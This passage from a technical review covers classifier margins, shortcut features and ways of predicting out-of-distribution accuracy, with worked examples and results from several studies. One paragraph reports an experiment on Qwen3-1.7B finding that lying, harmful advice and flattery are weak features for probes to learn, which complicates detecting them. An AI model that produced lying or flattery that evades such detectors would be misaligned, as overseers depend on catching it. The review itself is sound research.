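STAMP ranks the networks well on three of the four sets, but the usual validation score does slightly better on those three. STAMP's advantage is that it needs no disease labels, though a developer normally has those for the ID data anyway. Its correlation on RSNA is low partly because it covers all 14 conditions while the test covers one. When Mahbub and Biswas computed STAMP from the pneumonia output alone, the correlation rose to 0.663.

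For model selection, it is more useful to ask whether STAMP adds anything to the validation score. On VinDr-CXR, its partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for AUC on NIH images, was 0.545. STAMP also correlated with the networks' distance from the accuracy line on VinDr-CXR, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The strength of this correlation is uncertain because Mahbub and Biswas report values of 0.41 to 0.51 in their main results and 0.66 to 0.75 in an appendix.

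The results on everyday photographs are stronger. Mahbub and Biswas tried to predict the accuracy of 27 ImageNet networks on five shifted datasets. Related pairs in this test showed the same class, and Mahbub and Biswas first adjusted each network's scores to make probabilities more comparable across networks.

| Shifted data | Rank correlation | After controlling for ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
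| ObjectNet, unusual viewpoints and backgrounds | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Dollar Street, homes with different incomes | 0.940 | 0.804 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled an earlier network | 0.928 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings and other renditions | 0.911 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet-C, artificial corruptions | 0.905 | 0.662 |

These partial correlations are the best evidence in the three studies that an ID measurement can improve on validation accuracy when the classes stay the same. On ObjectNet, ten networks from ten different families gave a correlation of 0.986, so that result doesn't depend on comparing many sizes of the same design. However, the 27 networks differ in architecture and training, and STAMP may partly reflect a training method that improves both the score and OOD accuracy. Mahbub and Biswas didn't test whether STAMP can distinguish between copies of one network trained with different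 random seeds, where validation accuracy is least useful.

### Is STAMP a measure of margin?

STAMP rewards large distances between classes, as a margin does, but it also divides by the overall spread. This matters for the two classifiers A and B from the previous section, which have equal validation accuracy but margins with means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Applied to the signed distances from the boundary with two equally common classes, the STAMP formula gives

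μ² / (μ² + σ²).

This is 0.8 for both classifiers, so STAMP doesn't distinguish them, even though A withstands a fixed movement towards the boundary better than B. In this Gaussian example, STAMP depends only on μ/σ, which validation accuracy already determines. The high partial correlations must come from something the example leaves out, such as non-Gaussian outputs or differences among many classes.

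Testing the parts of the score separately also gives limited support to the margin account. Across 40 networks, a low distance between X-rays of the same patient had a rank correlation of −0.19 with AUC on VinDr-CXR, so it did not help by itself. A large distance between X-rays of random patients had a correlation of 0.64, and the full score reached 0.89. Mahbub and Biswas also measured the gap between the average outputs of different classes, which is closer to a margin. They report its correlation with STAMP (0.73), but not how well it predicted performance on the new X-rays.

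Their theory doesn't settle the matter, because one of its assumptions is that OOD error falls as the gap between classes grows. The bound derived from it is also too loose to be useful. In one version, the error on a class after the shift is at most

exp(−γ²/8) + 2Ld/γ,

where γ is the distance between the average output of that class and that of the nearest other class, L is the network's Lipschitz constant and d limits the size of the shift. Two lists of class probabilities can be at most √2 apart, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are. The first term is then exp(−0.25), or 78 percent. Even with perfectly separated classes and no shift at all, this bound allows the network to be wrong on 78 percent of the examples.

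The 14 outputs of an X-ray network don't have to add up to 1, so two patients' outputs could in principle be more than √2 apart. But the average squared distance between two random patients' outputs was only about 0.02 for most of the networks. With γ² = 0.02, the first term is more than 99 percent.

Another version replaces the first term with 4(1 − STAMP)/STAMP, which is below 100 percent only if STAMP exceeds 0.8. Three of the 44 X-ray networks exceed 0.8, and the highest, at 0.805, has a limit of 97 percent. A version that uses the spread within each class can give a lower limit. If γ is 1 and the standard deviation within the class is 0.1, it limits the error to 4 percent without a shift, but a shift with Ld = 0.01 raises that limit to 22 percent. The case for STAMP therefore depends on its correlations.

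### Compressed classes and transfer to new ones

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found that networks that compress each class more tend to do worse on new data. This looks like the opposite of the margin account, but the new data here consist of new classes. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. All the networks had more than 99 percent training accuracy and between 88 and 95 percent test accuracy. Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The probe's accuracy was the outcome they tried to predict.

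To describe the geometry of the original classes, they treated the activations for each class as a cloud of points. They then asked how many dimensions are needed to keep the clouds apart. Project all the activations onto a random space with fewer dimensions, and let N be the smallest number of dimensions for which a linear classifier can still separate the clouds at least half the time. For P clouds, the theory behind their measures gives

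N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud's variation affects separation. R is the size of the clouds relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a cloud shrinks without becoming easier to separate. With two clouds, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 8 lowers N from about 11 to 9, so lower-dimensional clouds are easier to separate.

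But networks with a lower D or a lower Ψ had lower probe accuracy on the new classes. This held across architectures, network sizes, both optimisers and both sets of new classes, while ID accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy. A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, also predicted probe accuracy well. It is the square of the sum of a cloud's variances along its principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and near 1 when one variance dominates.

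Shrinking a class towards its centre tends to move its examples away from the boundary, so the margin account would seem to favour this compression. But new classes may need the variation that compression removes. Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates. The first is +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and the second records whether the surface has stripes. If training shrinks the second coordinate to zero, the boundary between animals and vehicles still has a margin of 1 on every example, but a linear probe can no longer tell a zebra from a horse.

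Chou and colleagues also tested corrupted images with the original classes. On these images, ID accuracy was the best predictor and their finding about compression did not hold, so their results don't contradict the margin argument for shifts that keep the classes the same. They do show that a developer who plans to reuse a network's features for another task should not choose the network by margin or validation accuracy alone. Untrained networks also have high dimension but generalise poorly, so comparing dimension is informative only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

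### Two sets of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then applied their rule to published networks. The PyTorch software library provides two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2, for many architectures, and v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. For 20 architectures, they measured D and Ψ on ImageNet images and predicted that the version with higher values of both would transfer better. They made no prediction if the differences were within the measurement error. They tested the predictions against linear-probe accuracy on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

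RegNet_Y (1.6GF) illustrates the pattern. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0 percent in v1 to 80.9 percent in v2, while D fell from 11.1 to 8.6. The probe's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 79.5 percent on flowers and from 42.8 to 25.9 percent on aircraft, though it rose slightly on pets. For ViT-H, a large vision transformer, D also fell, from 9.9 to 8.3, but v2 did better than v1 on seven of the nine datasets.

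The rule gives a prediction for 14 architectures in the results table, which account for 126 comparisons, and it was right in 92 of them (73 percent). Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37 percent for ID accuracy, but that figure equals 67 out of 180, so it probably covers all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times (32 percent).

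This contrast makes the rule look more discriminating than it is. The rule chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, and choosing v1 every time would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67 percent. The rule did better than that only because of one network, WideResNet-50, for which it chose v2, which was right on eight of the nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to one family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. There is good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer, but much weaker evidence that D and Ψ identify when this happens. Other measures of class geometry, alone or in pairs, were right in 62 to 76 percent of cases.

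The advantage of v1 also depended on keeping the features frozen. When Chou and colleagues retrained all the weights on flowers or cars, both versions eventually reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### What unlabelled target data add

All the measures so far use only ID data. A developer who has some night photographs without labels can also look at the network's confidence on them, meaning the highest class probability in its output. Garg and others introduced a popular method of this kind, average thresholded confidence, in 2022. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe how it works:

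1. On labelled validation data, find the threshold for which the share of examples with higher confidence equals the validation accuracy.
2. On the unlabelled new data, measure the share of examples with confidence above that threshold. This share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a pedestrian classifier has 95 percent validation accuracy, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 95 percent of the daytime photographs. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 81 percent of the night photographs, its estimated accuracy at night is 81 percent. A simpler method subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. If average confidence falls from 93 percent in the day to 80 percent at night, the estimate is 95 − 13 = 82 percent.

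Both methods are closely related to margins. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)), where m is the output margin. The label determines the sign of m, but confidence depends only on |m|. Thresholded confidence therefore estimates accuracy from the share of new examples that are far from the boundary, on either side.

For Classifier A, this method works when the shift is small but fails for the two larger shifts below. Validation accuracy is 97.7 percent, and the same share of validation examples is more than about 0.21 from the boundary. The accuracy estimate for shifted data is the share of examples beyond that distance, on either side. If every point moves 0.5 towards the boundary, the estimate is 94.6 percent, close to the true accuracy of 93.3 percent. If every point moves 2 in the same direction, the estimate is 84 percent but the true accuracy is 50 percent. If every point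 moves 4, the estimate is 97.7 percent again because most examples are now far from the boundary on the wrong side, and the true accuracy is 2.3 percent.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten methods that use unlabelled target data rank networks by OOD accuracy, using 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. The table shows the rank correlations of three methods on some of the datasets. Agreement is Baek and colleagues' method. The label-frequency method compares how often a network predicts each class on the new data with how often that class occurs in the validation data.

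| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

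Thresholded confidence had a correlation above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, and agreement on 20. But several of their best results were on shifts where validation accuracy already ranked the models well. ImageNet-V2, for instance, left little room for improvement. On Camelyon17, where validation accuracy failed, thresholded confidence had a weak correlation and agreement ranked the models largely in reverse order. The label-frequency method did well there, but a developer without labels could not have known to choose it.

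Mahbub and Biswas also found that using target data doesn't guarantee an improvement. On their four X-ray test sets, thresholded confidence and agreement had average rank correlations with performance of 0.38 and 0.32, compared with 0.73 for AUC on the NIH images. However, both methods suit tasks with one correct class per input, and an X-ray can show several conditions.

Deng and colleagues argue that confidence should be combined with the variety of a network's predictions, since a network can be confident while assigning nearly every input to a few classes. In their experiments, measures that combined the two generally did best, especially the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. But in ODP-Bench, the nuclear norm exceeded 0.7 on only seven datasets. Variety is also misleading when the new data contain only one class. The correct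 answer for every blond man in CelebA is "blond", so a perfect network's predictions would not match the label frequencies in the validation data. This probably explains the correlation of −0.92.

That explanation doesn't cover why confidence did poorly on the same images. The CelebA training photographs contain mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and Yu and colleagues report that networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. To check whether the narrow target group was the problem, they tested five methods, including thresholded confidence, on one PACS category at a time. Each of these groups also contains a single class, but no strong misleading cue. Thresholded confidence had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88 on them, compared with 0.39 on the blond men.

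## Large margins built on features that do not carry over

In the CelebA photographs, where most of the blond people are women, gender is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but not on the new data. The hair itself is a stable feature because it predicts the label in both. A classifier can get a large margin from either kind of feature, and the margin formula doesn't distinguish between them.

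### Two features that agree in training

Suppose each example has two features. The stable one is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and the spurious one is +3 or −3. Their signs always match in the training and validation data, so the positive examples are at (1, 3) and the negative ones at (−1, −3). The max-margin classifier has weights proportional to (1, 3), and its margin is √(1² + 3²) = √10, or about 3.16. A classifier that uses only the stable feature has a margin of 1. Both classifiers get every training and validation example right.

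Now suppose the spurious feature changes sign, so the positive examples are at (1, −3) and the negative ones at (−1, 3). The max-margin classifier now has a margin of (1 − 9)/√10 = −2.53 and misclassifies every example, while the other classifier still has a margin of 1 and makes no errors. This is consistent with the displacement bound, because the change moves every example 6 units, nearly twice the max-margin classifier's original margin.

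The problem disappears if the training data include a single exception, a positive example at (1, −3). Any weight on the spurious feature would then raise the score of this example or the one at (1, 3) and lower the score of the other. The max-margin classifier therefore uses only the stable feature, with a margin of 1, even if the features agree in a million other examples.

Real training sets usually contain exceptions, but these don't correct real classifiers the way they do in this example. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, 5 percent of the waterbirds appear against land, yet ordinary networks still rely on the background.

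### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) offer two explanations in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. The first depends on some examples being harder to classify than others. A half-hidden cow, for instance, may lie close to the boundary of any classifier that uses only the animal's features. Adding training examples can never widen the margin available from the stable features and usually narrows it, because a larger sample contains harder cases. If 10,000 cows stand on grass and 100 on sand, the hardest cow on grass is probably harder than the hardest cow on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference geometric skew.

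To see its effect, keep the spurious feature at ±3 but let the stable feature vary in strength. Suppose its value is at least 1 in the examples where the features agree, and at least 5 in the few where they disagree. (For negative examples, reverse the signs.) The stable feature alone separates everything with a margin of 1. But weights of 0.83 on the stable feature and 0.55 on the spurious one give a margin of about 2.5 to the hardest examples of both kinds:

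- agreeing: 0.83 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 ≈ 2.5
- disagreeing: 0.83 × 5 − 0.55 × 3 ≈ 2.5

This is now the max-margin classifier. It gets every training example right, but it will misclassify any new disagreeing example whose stable value is below 2. The training set had no such examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let κ be the margin that the stable features give on the whole training set, divided by the margin they give on the disagreeing examples alone. In the example above, κ is 1/5. If the spurious feature is ±1 and we scale the weights so that the smallest value of y(w·x + b) is 1, then, apart from small correction terms, the max-margin weight on the spurious feature satisfies

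1 − 2√κ ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/κ − 1.

With κ = 0.01, the feature's weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the feature lowers the margin of the nearest agreeing examples from 1 to −0.6 or less. With κ = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so flipping the feature does little harm.

They checked the premise on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and on two classes of CIFAR-10. They converted each image into many random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes, and added one spurious feature. On both datasets, the largest margin achievable from the image features alone shrank as the training set grew. As the share of training examples whose spurious feature agreed with the label rose from 50 to 100 percent, the max-margin classifier did steadily worse on data with that feature flipped.

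Neural networks behaved similarly. In one experiment, coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images matched the class in half the training images, and a residual network lost about ten points of accuracy or more when that correlation no longer held. In a second experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted about 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, nearly all blue and about 20 green. Colour had no relation to the animal, yet accuracy fell by 20 points or more when every test photograph was green.

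Their explanation is that each photograph appears in both the blue and the green colour channels, at different strengths. Subtracting the green channel from the blue gives a copy of the picture at about 90 percent of its original strength if the tint is blue, and a negative of that copy if the tint is green. A classifier can widen its margin on blue photographs by also using this difference, but in green photographs the difference then counts as evidence for the wrong animal. The failure was less severe when 10 percent of the training photographs were green.

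One remedy, which requires knowing which examples disagree, is to scale down their margins so that they become the hard cases. In the example with stable values of 1 and 5, dividing the disagreeing margins by five makes using the stable feature alone the best solution again.

### Memorising the exceptions

A classifier with enough features can also fit the exceptions one by one. In the earlier example, with a stable feature of exactly ±1 and a spurious one of ±3, if each disagreeing example also has noise of length 10 in its own direction, a small weight on that direction is enough to classify the example correctly. If we ignore noise in the agreeing examples, which are too numerous to be worth memorising, the max-margin classifier for a training set with two disagreeing examples has a margin of 2.5 on the whole set. New disagreeing examples have different noise, so the memorised weights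 don't help, and the margin on these examples is about −1.7. The classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the stable one until there are 23 disagreeing examples, when memorising them requires so much weight that the stable feature contributes more.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare training with and without such noise, in a simulation where the features agree in 90 percent of examples. In both cases the classifier learns the spurious feature first. Without noise, it then has to use the stable feature to fit the exceptions, and does well on new data. With noise, it memorises the exceptions, the training loss goes to zero, and nothing pushes it towards the stable feature. They prove that, in a suitable limit, a linear classifier trained with this noise gets every training example right but labels every new example by the spurious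 feature. If that feature is unrelated to the label in the new data, accuracy is 50 percent.

Something similar may happen in real networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the correct answers on minority training examples to a small share of a network's neurons. Disturbing those neurons greatly reduced accuracy on the minority but hardly changed it on the majority.

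### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues' second explanation applies even when the max-margin classifier would ignore the spurious feature. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution only in the long run, and developers stop training long before then. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, so they influence the first steps about equally. If a ±1 spurious feature matches the label in a share p of the examples, those steps increase its weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Later steps take a very long time to remove this weight, because the gradients shrink as the classifier fits the data. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance between the number of matching and non-matching examples statistical skew.

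With two features of ±1 and an exponential loss, the weights after training time t have an exact formula:

w_stable + w_spurious = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_stable − w_spurious = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The first line is the output margin on agreeing examples, and the second is the margin on disagreeing ones. With p = 0.9, the spurious weight is 46 percent of the stable weight at t = 10, 17 percent at t = 1,000 and still 8 percent at t = 1,000,000. With p = 0.5, the spurious weight is zero at every t. At t = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the classifier gets disagreeing examples right if the spurious feature keeps its size, but makes mistakes on them if the feature is six times as strong in the new data.

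Larger spurious features have a larger head start. In a simplified network model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that the spurious feature contributes faster than the stable one at the start of training exactly when

β_spurious · (2p − 1) > β_stable,

where β is the strength of a feature. For a linear classifier, the strengths are the squared feature values. With values of 3 and 1 and p = 0.9, the comparison is 7.2 against 1.

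Testing statistical skew on its own requires data without geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a set, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed, so that the two groups contained equally hard cases. They then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones by about ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the balanced set wasn't completely robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

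Duplicating the disagreeing examples instead removes statistical skew. It leaves geometric skew in place because duplicates do not change the max-margin classifier, so it also isolates the effect of geometric skew.

### Uniform margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that the preference for large margins itself leads classifiers to rely on features that do not carry over. In their simulation, the stable feature is ±1, the spurious feature is ±10 and has the same sign as the stable one 90 percent of the time, and 298 other features contain only noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the signs of those two features match only 10 percent of the time. The classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40 percent of the test examples.

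This classifier has fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters can't be the reason. Puli and colleagues prove that, with few enough disagreeing examples, enough noise features and a strong enough shortcut, the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature and gets at least half of the new disagreeing examples wrong. The proof constructs a classifier like the one above that memorised exceptions, and shows that it needs a shorter weight vector than any classifier that relies mainly on the stable feature.

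They propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example in this simulation the same margin. A classifier that relies on the shortcut tends to give agreeing examples larger margins than disagreeing ones. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are fewer features than training examples and all the training margins are equal, the classifier must be using the stable feature alone. (This needs at least one disagreeing example, which 1,000 draws at 90 percent agreement practically guarantee.)

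Ordinary training uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) for an output margin m, which keeps falling as m grows. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that fall to a minimum and then rise. The simplest is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²,

known as spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and others had proposed earlier for a different reason. With λ = 0.1 it is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so training pulls all the margins towards that value. A second loss replaces λm² with λ·log(1 + m²), and a third, the stitched loss, reverses direction beyond a chosen margin.

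Puli and colleagues tested the losses on Waterbirds, on hair colour in CelebA and on CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not and mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut. They measured accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men in CelebA. The table shows the results when they chose all settings by validation accuracy, averaged over the classes, without knowing the groups. Just Train Twice, an existing method, trains one network, uses it to guess which examples go against the shortcut, and gives those examples more weight when training a second.

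| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 77.9% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Stitched loss | 74.5% | 76.7% | 66.0% |

When Puli and colleagues chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, ordinary training reached 72.8 percent on CelebA, 15 points higher than when they chose by overall validation accuracy. The best ordinary run used a high learning rate and strong weight decay. Its loss was nearly the same on agreeing and disagreeing examples, as the uniform-margin account predicts.

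The gains over ordinary training are fairly consistent, but each result averages only two runs. The new losses also had separate settings for each class, which may have helped them on data with unequal class sizes. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports a gain of 8.5 points over weight decay on data with an artificial shortcut, but the settings were tuned on the test set.

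### When uniform margins fail

If the features always agree in training, equal margins across training examples don't show which feature the classifier uses. In the first example, the max-margin classifier gives every training example a margin of 3.16, and a classifier that uses only the shortcut gives every one a margin of 3.

A classifier can also meet the uniform-margin condition by memorising examples. The classifier that memorised two exceptions gave every training example a margin of 2.5 while relying mostly on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring fewer features than examples, but modern networks usually have far more weights than examples. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that uniform-margin solutions are then no longer unique. They rely on weight decay to select a good one, and the evidence that it does so is experimental.

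A classifier can use the shortcut even without memorisation if the stable feature varies in strength. Suppose the stable feature is 1 in all the agreeing examples and 5 in all the disagreeing ones. The only linear classifier with equal margins then has weights of 0.83 and 0.55. This is also the classifier that maximises the margin, and it uses the shortcut. A network could avoid using the shortcut by learning to treat 1 and 5 alike, but the loss doesn't require it to.

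Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, make a related objection. They prove that as λ grows in spectral decoupling, the boundary of a linear network approaches the one it would get from squared error, and that squared error has its own preference for common features. For example, let 90 percent of the examples cluster around ±1 in one direction, the shortcut, and 10 percent around ±1 in a perpendicular direction. If the variance within each cluster is σ², squared error gives these directions weights of

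0.9/(σ² + 0.9) and 0.1/(σ² + 0.1).

Both weights are close to 1 when the variance σ² is almost zero, but they are 0.9 and 0.5 when σ² = 0.1. The boundary then tilts towards the shortcut, even though the training does not maximise a margin. In a small experiment with a two-layer network, strong spectral decoupling produced nearly the same boundary as squared error.

Large margins are thus one of several causes of shortcut use, and other methods can do better than the margin losses on some benchmarks. Bayat and colleagues train two networks on different halves of the data and use each one's predictions on the other half to find examples that ordinary training gets right only by memorising them. They then train a final network in which these examples have more influence. Without using any group labels, this network reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1 percent on Waterbirds and 89.9 percent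 on CelebA, well above the results with the margin losses, but only 68.1 percent on CivilComments. The two studies' baselines differ by a few points, too little to explain the gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Which feature a classifier learns

Exceptions matter less if a developer can predict which of two features a classifier will rely on. A 2026 experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B was designed to measure this for 37 features of text, such as language, the presence of code, formality and lying. For each pair of features, the two always matched in the training texts. For example, one class might be Spanish passages with code and the other English passages without it. The test then used the two missing combinations, Spanish without code and English with code, to see which feature the classifier had learned. There were valid sets of texts for 663 pairs, and classifiers were trained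 on both ways of matching the features in each pair, which gave 1,326 comparisons.

The outcome of a contest was the average log-odds with which the classifier followed one feature rather than the other. The experiment then assigned each feature a single strength, so that

outcome ≈ strength of feature A − strength of feature B.

The strengths work like the Elo ratings of chess players. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of the left-out pair in 92.4 percent of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5 percent for linear probes. Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest, which is a concern for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

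For probes, a feature's strength closely tracked how much it changed the model's average activations. To see why, suppose that in the two-feature example one feature shifts the activations by a vector u and the other by a perpendicular vector v. A probe trained on texts with both features or neither points roughly along u + v. Its score for a text with only the first feature is proportional to ‖u‖² − ‖v‖². With lengths of 1 and 3, that is 1 − 9 = −8, the numerator of the −2.53 above. The score is negative because the second feature is larger, so the probe classifies the text by that feature's absence.

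Fine-tuning changes the activations themselves, and the relationship was much weaker for fine-tuned models. The rank correlation between strength and activation difference was 0.63 for activations averaged over the passage and 0.85 for activations taken where the model gives its answer. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but barely affected probes.

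In the same experiment, adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, was enough for the model to classify the other correctly in 69 percent of pairs. This failed systematically when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7, which corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to 1. The effect of individual counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the training data. When two features were nearly equal in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, so such near-ties may explain some of the differences between random seeds.

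An AI system did most of the work on the experiment, other AI models generated and checked the passages, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experiment's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being right. The author's biggest worry is how the passages were made. The ranking also covers only two features at a time, and it partly failed when six features competed.

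### The part of a margin that survives

For a linear classifier, we can split each example's margin into a part S from stable features and a part U from spurious ones. The training margin is S + U. If the spurious features flip sign, the margin becomes S − U. In the first example, the max-margin classifier has S = 0.32 and U = 2.85, while the classifier that uses only the stable feature has S = 1 and U = 0.

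The displacement argument still holds for S. If the shift also weakens the stable feature, for example because the animals are half hidden as well as on the wrong background, a classifier with a larger S can tolerate more weakening. A margin therefore helps only when it comes from features that keep the same relation to the label, and a classifier with a large total margin may get little of it from such features.

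Training data in which the features always agree can't show which feature is stable. Suppose the feature with values of ±3 is the stable one and the feature with values of ±1 flips in the new data. The training set is the same, but the max-margin classifier gets every new example right, with a margin of 2.53, and the classifier that uses only the smaller feature gets every one wrong. Preferring large margins is a good policy if the features that change the inputs most tend to be the stable ones. This may not hold for photographs of animals, where the background often covers more of the image than the animal does.

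A small margin doesn't show that a network has avoided shortcuts either. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which using every feature would give the largest margin, and found that networks used only the simplest. In one dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of network reached 100 percent accuracy. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on their predictions, but when the digits were replaced, accuracy fell to chance, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4 percent right.

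In these cases the shortcut reduces the margin. The preference for simple features isn't fixed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted it towards either half of similar images by changing the function that each unit of the network applies, though with enough training the networks mostly relied on the simple features. Enlarging the margin directly had less effect on this preference. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on their synthetic data to withstand small worst-case changes to the input, the margins grew somewhat, but the networks still ignored all the complex features.

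## Why margins differ between models

Even if margins predicted accuracy on shifted data perfectly, we would still want to know why one classifier has larger margins than another, because whatever in training produced them may also have changed OOD accuracy independently of the margins. Suppose training on more varied photographs both widens a network's margins and stops it from relying on the background. Margins would then correlate with accuracy on photographs taken at night, but widening them in some other way might not improve that accuracy.

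Margins may differ between models for reasons that include the optimiser, the length of training, the data, the order in which a network learns features, and chance. A cause matters most here if it can change the margins without changing validation accuracy.

### Gradient descent and training time

The usual training loss has no term for the geometric margin. Even so, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the max-margin solution whenever some linear classifier separates the training data. The theorem covers the logistic loss and other losses that fall exponentially as the output margin grows. After t steps, the weights are

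w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the weight vector of the hard-margin SVM and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of w approaches the direction of ŵ.

This happens because an example with output margin m influences each training step in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have output margins of 2 and 4, the first has about 7 times (e²) as much influence as the second. When the weights have grown to five times their original size, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary affect the weights, just as only the support vectors determine an SVM.

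Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin very slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) obtains the same rate from a more general result about steepest descent. According to Soudry and colleagues, loss functions that fall only polynomially as the margin grows do not lead to the max-margin classifier.

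Two models can therefore have different margins just because one trained for longer. The table shows how a convolutional network changed during long training on CIFAR-10.

| Epochs | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss | Length of last-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.5 |

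Between epochs 400 and 4,000, validation error fell by only 0.2 points, so networks with practically the same validation accuracy can differ tenfold in training time. The validation loss kept rising because larger weights increase the loss from each remaining mistake. A developer who chose among these four checkpoints by validation loss would have kept the first, which has the most errors. Soudry and colleagues suggest that some form of margin was still growing in the later epochs, but they measured only the loss, the error and the weights. Their theorem also doesn't strictly apply to this network, because it covers a deep network only if a single layer is training and the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

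### Adam and the max-norm margin

Adam is the standard optimiser for many large networks. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount per step, whether its gradient is large or small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that this changes which margin a linear classifier maximises. Adam approaches the largest possible max-norm margin, which is the smallest value of

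y(w·x) / (largest weight, ignoring signs)

over the training set. Dividing by the largest weight instead of the length of w amounts to measuring the distance to the boundary by the total change to all the features instead of in a straight line.

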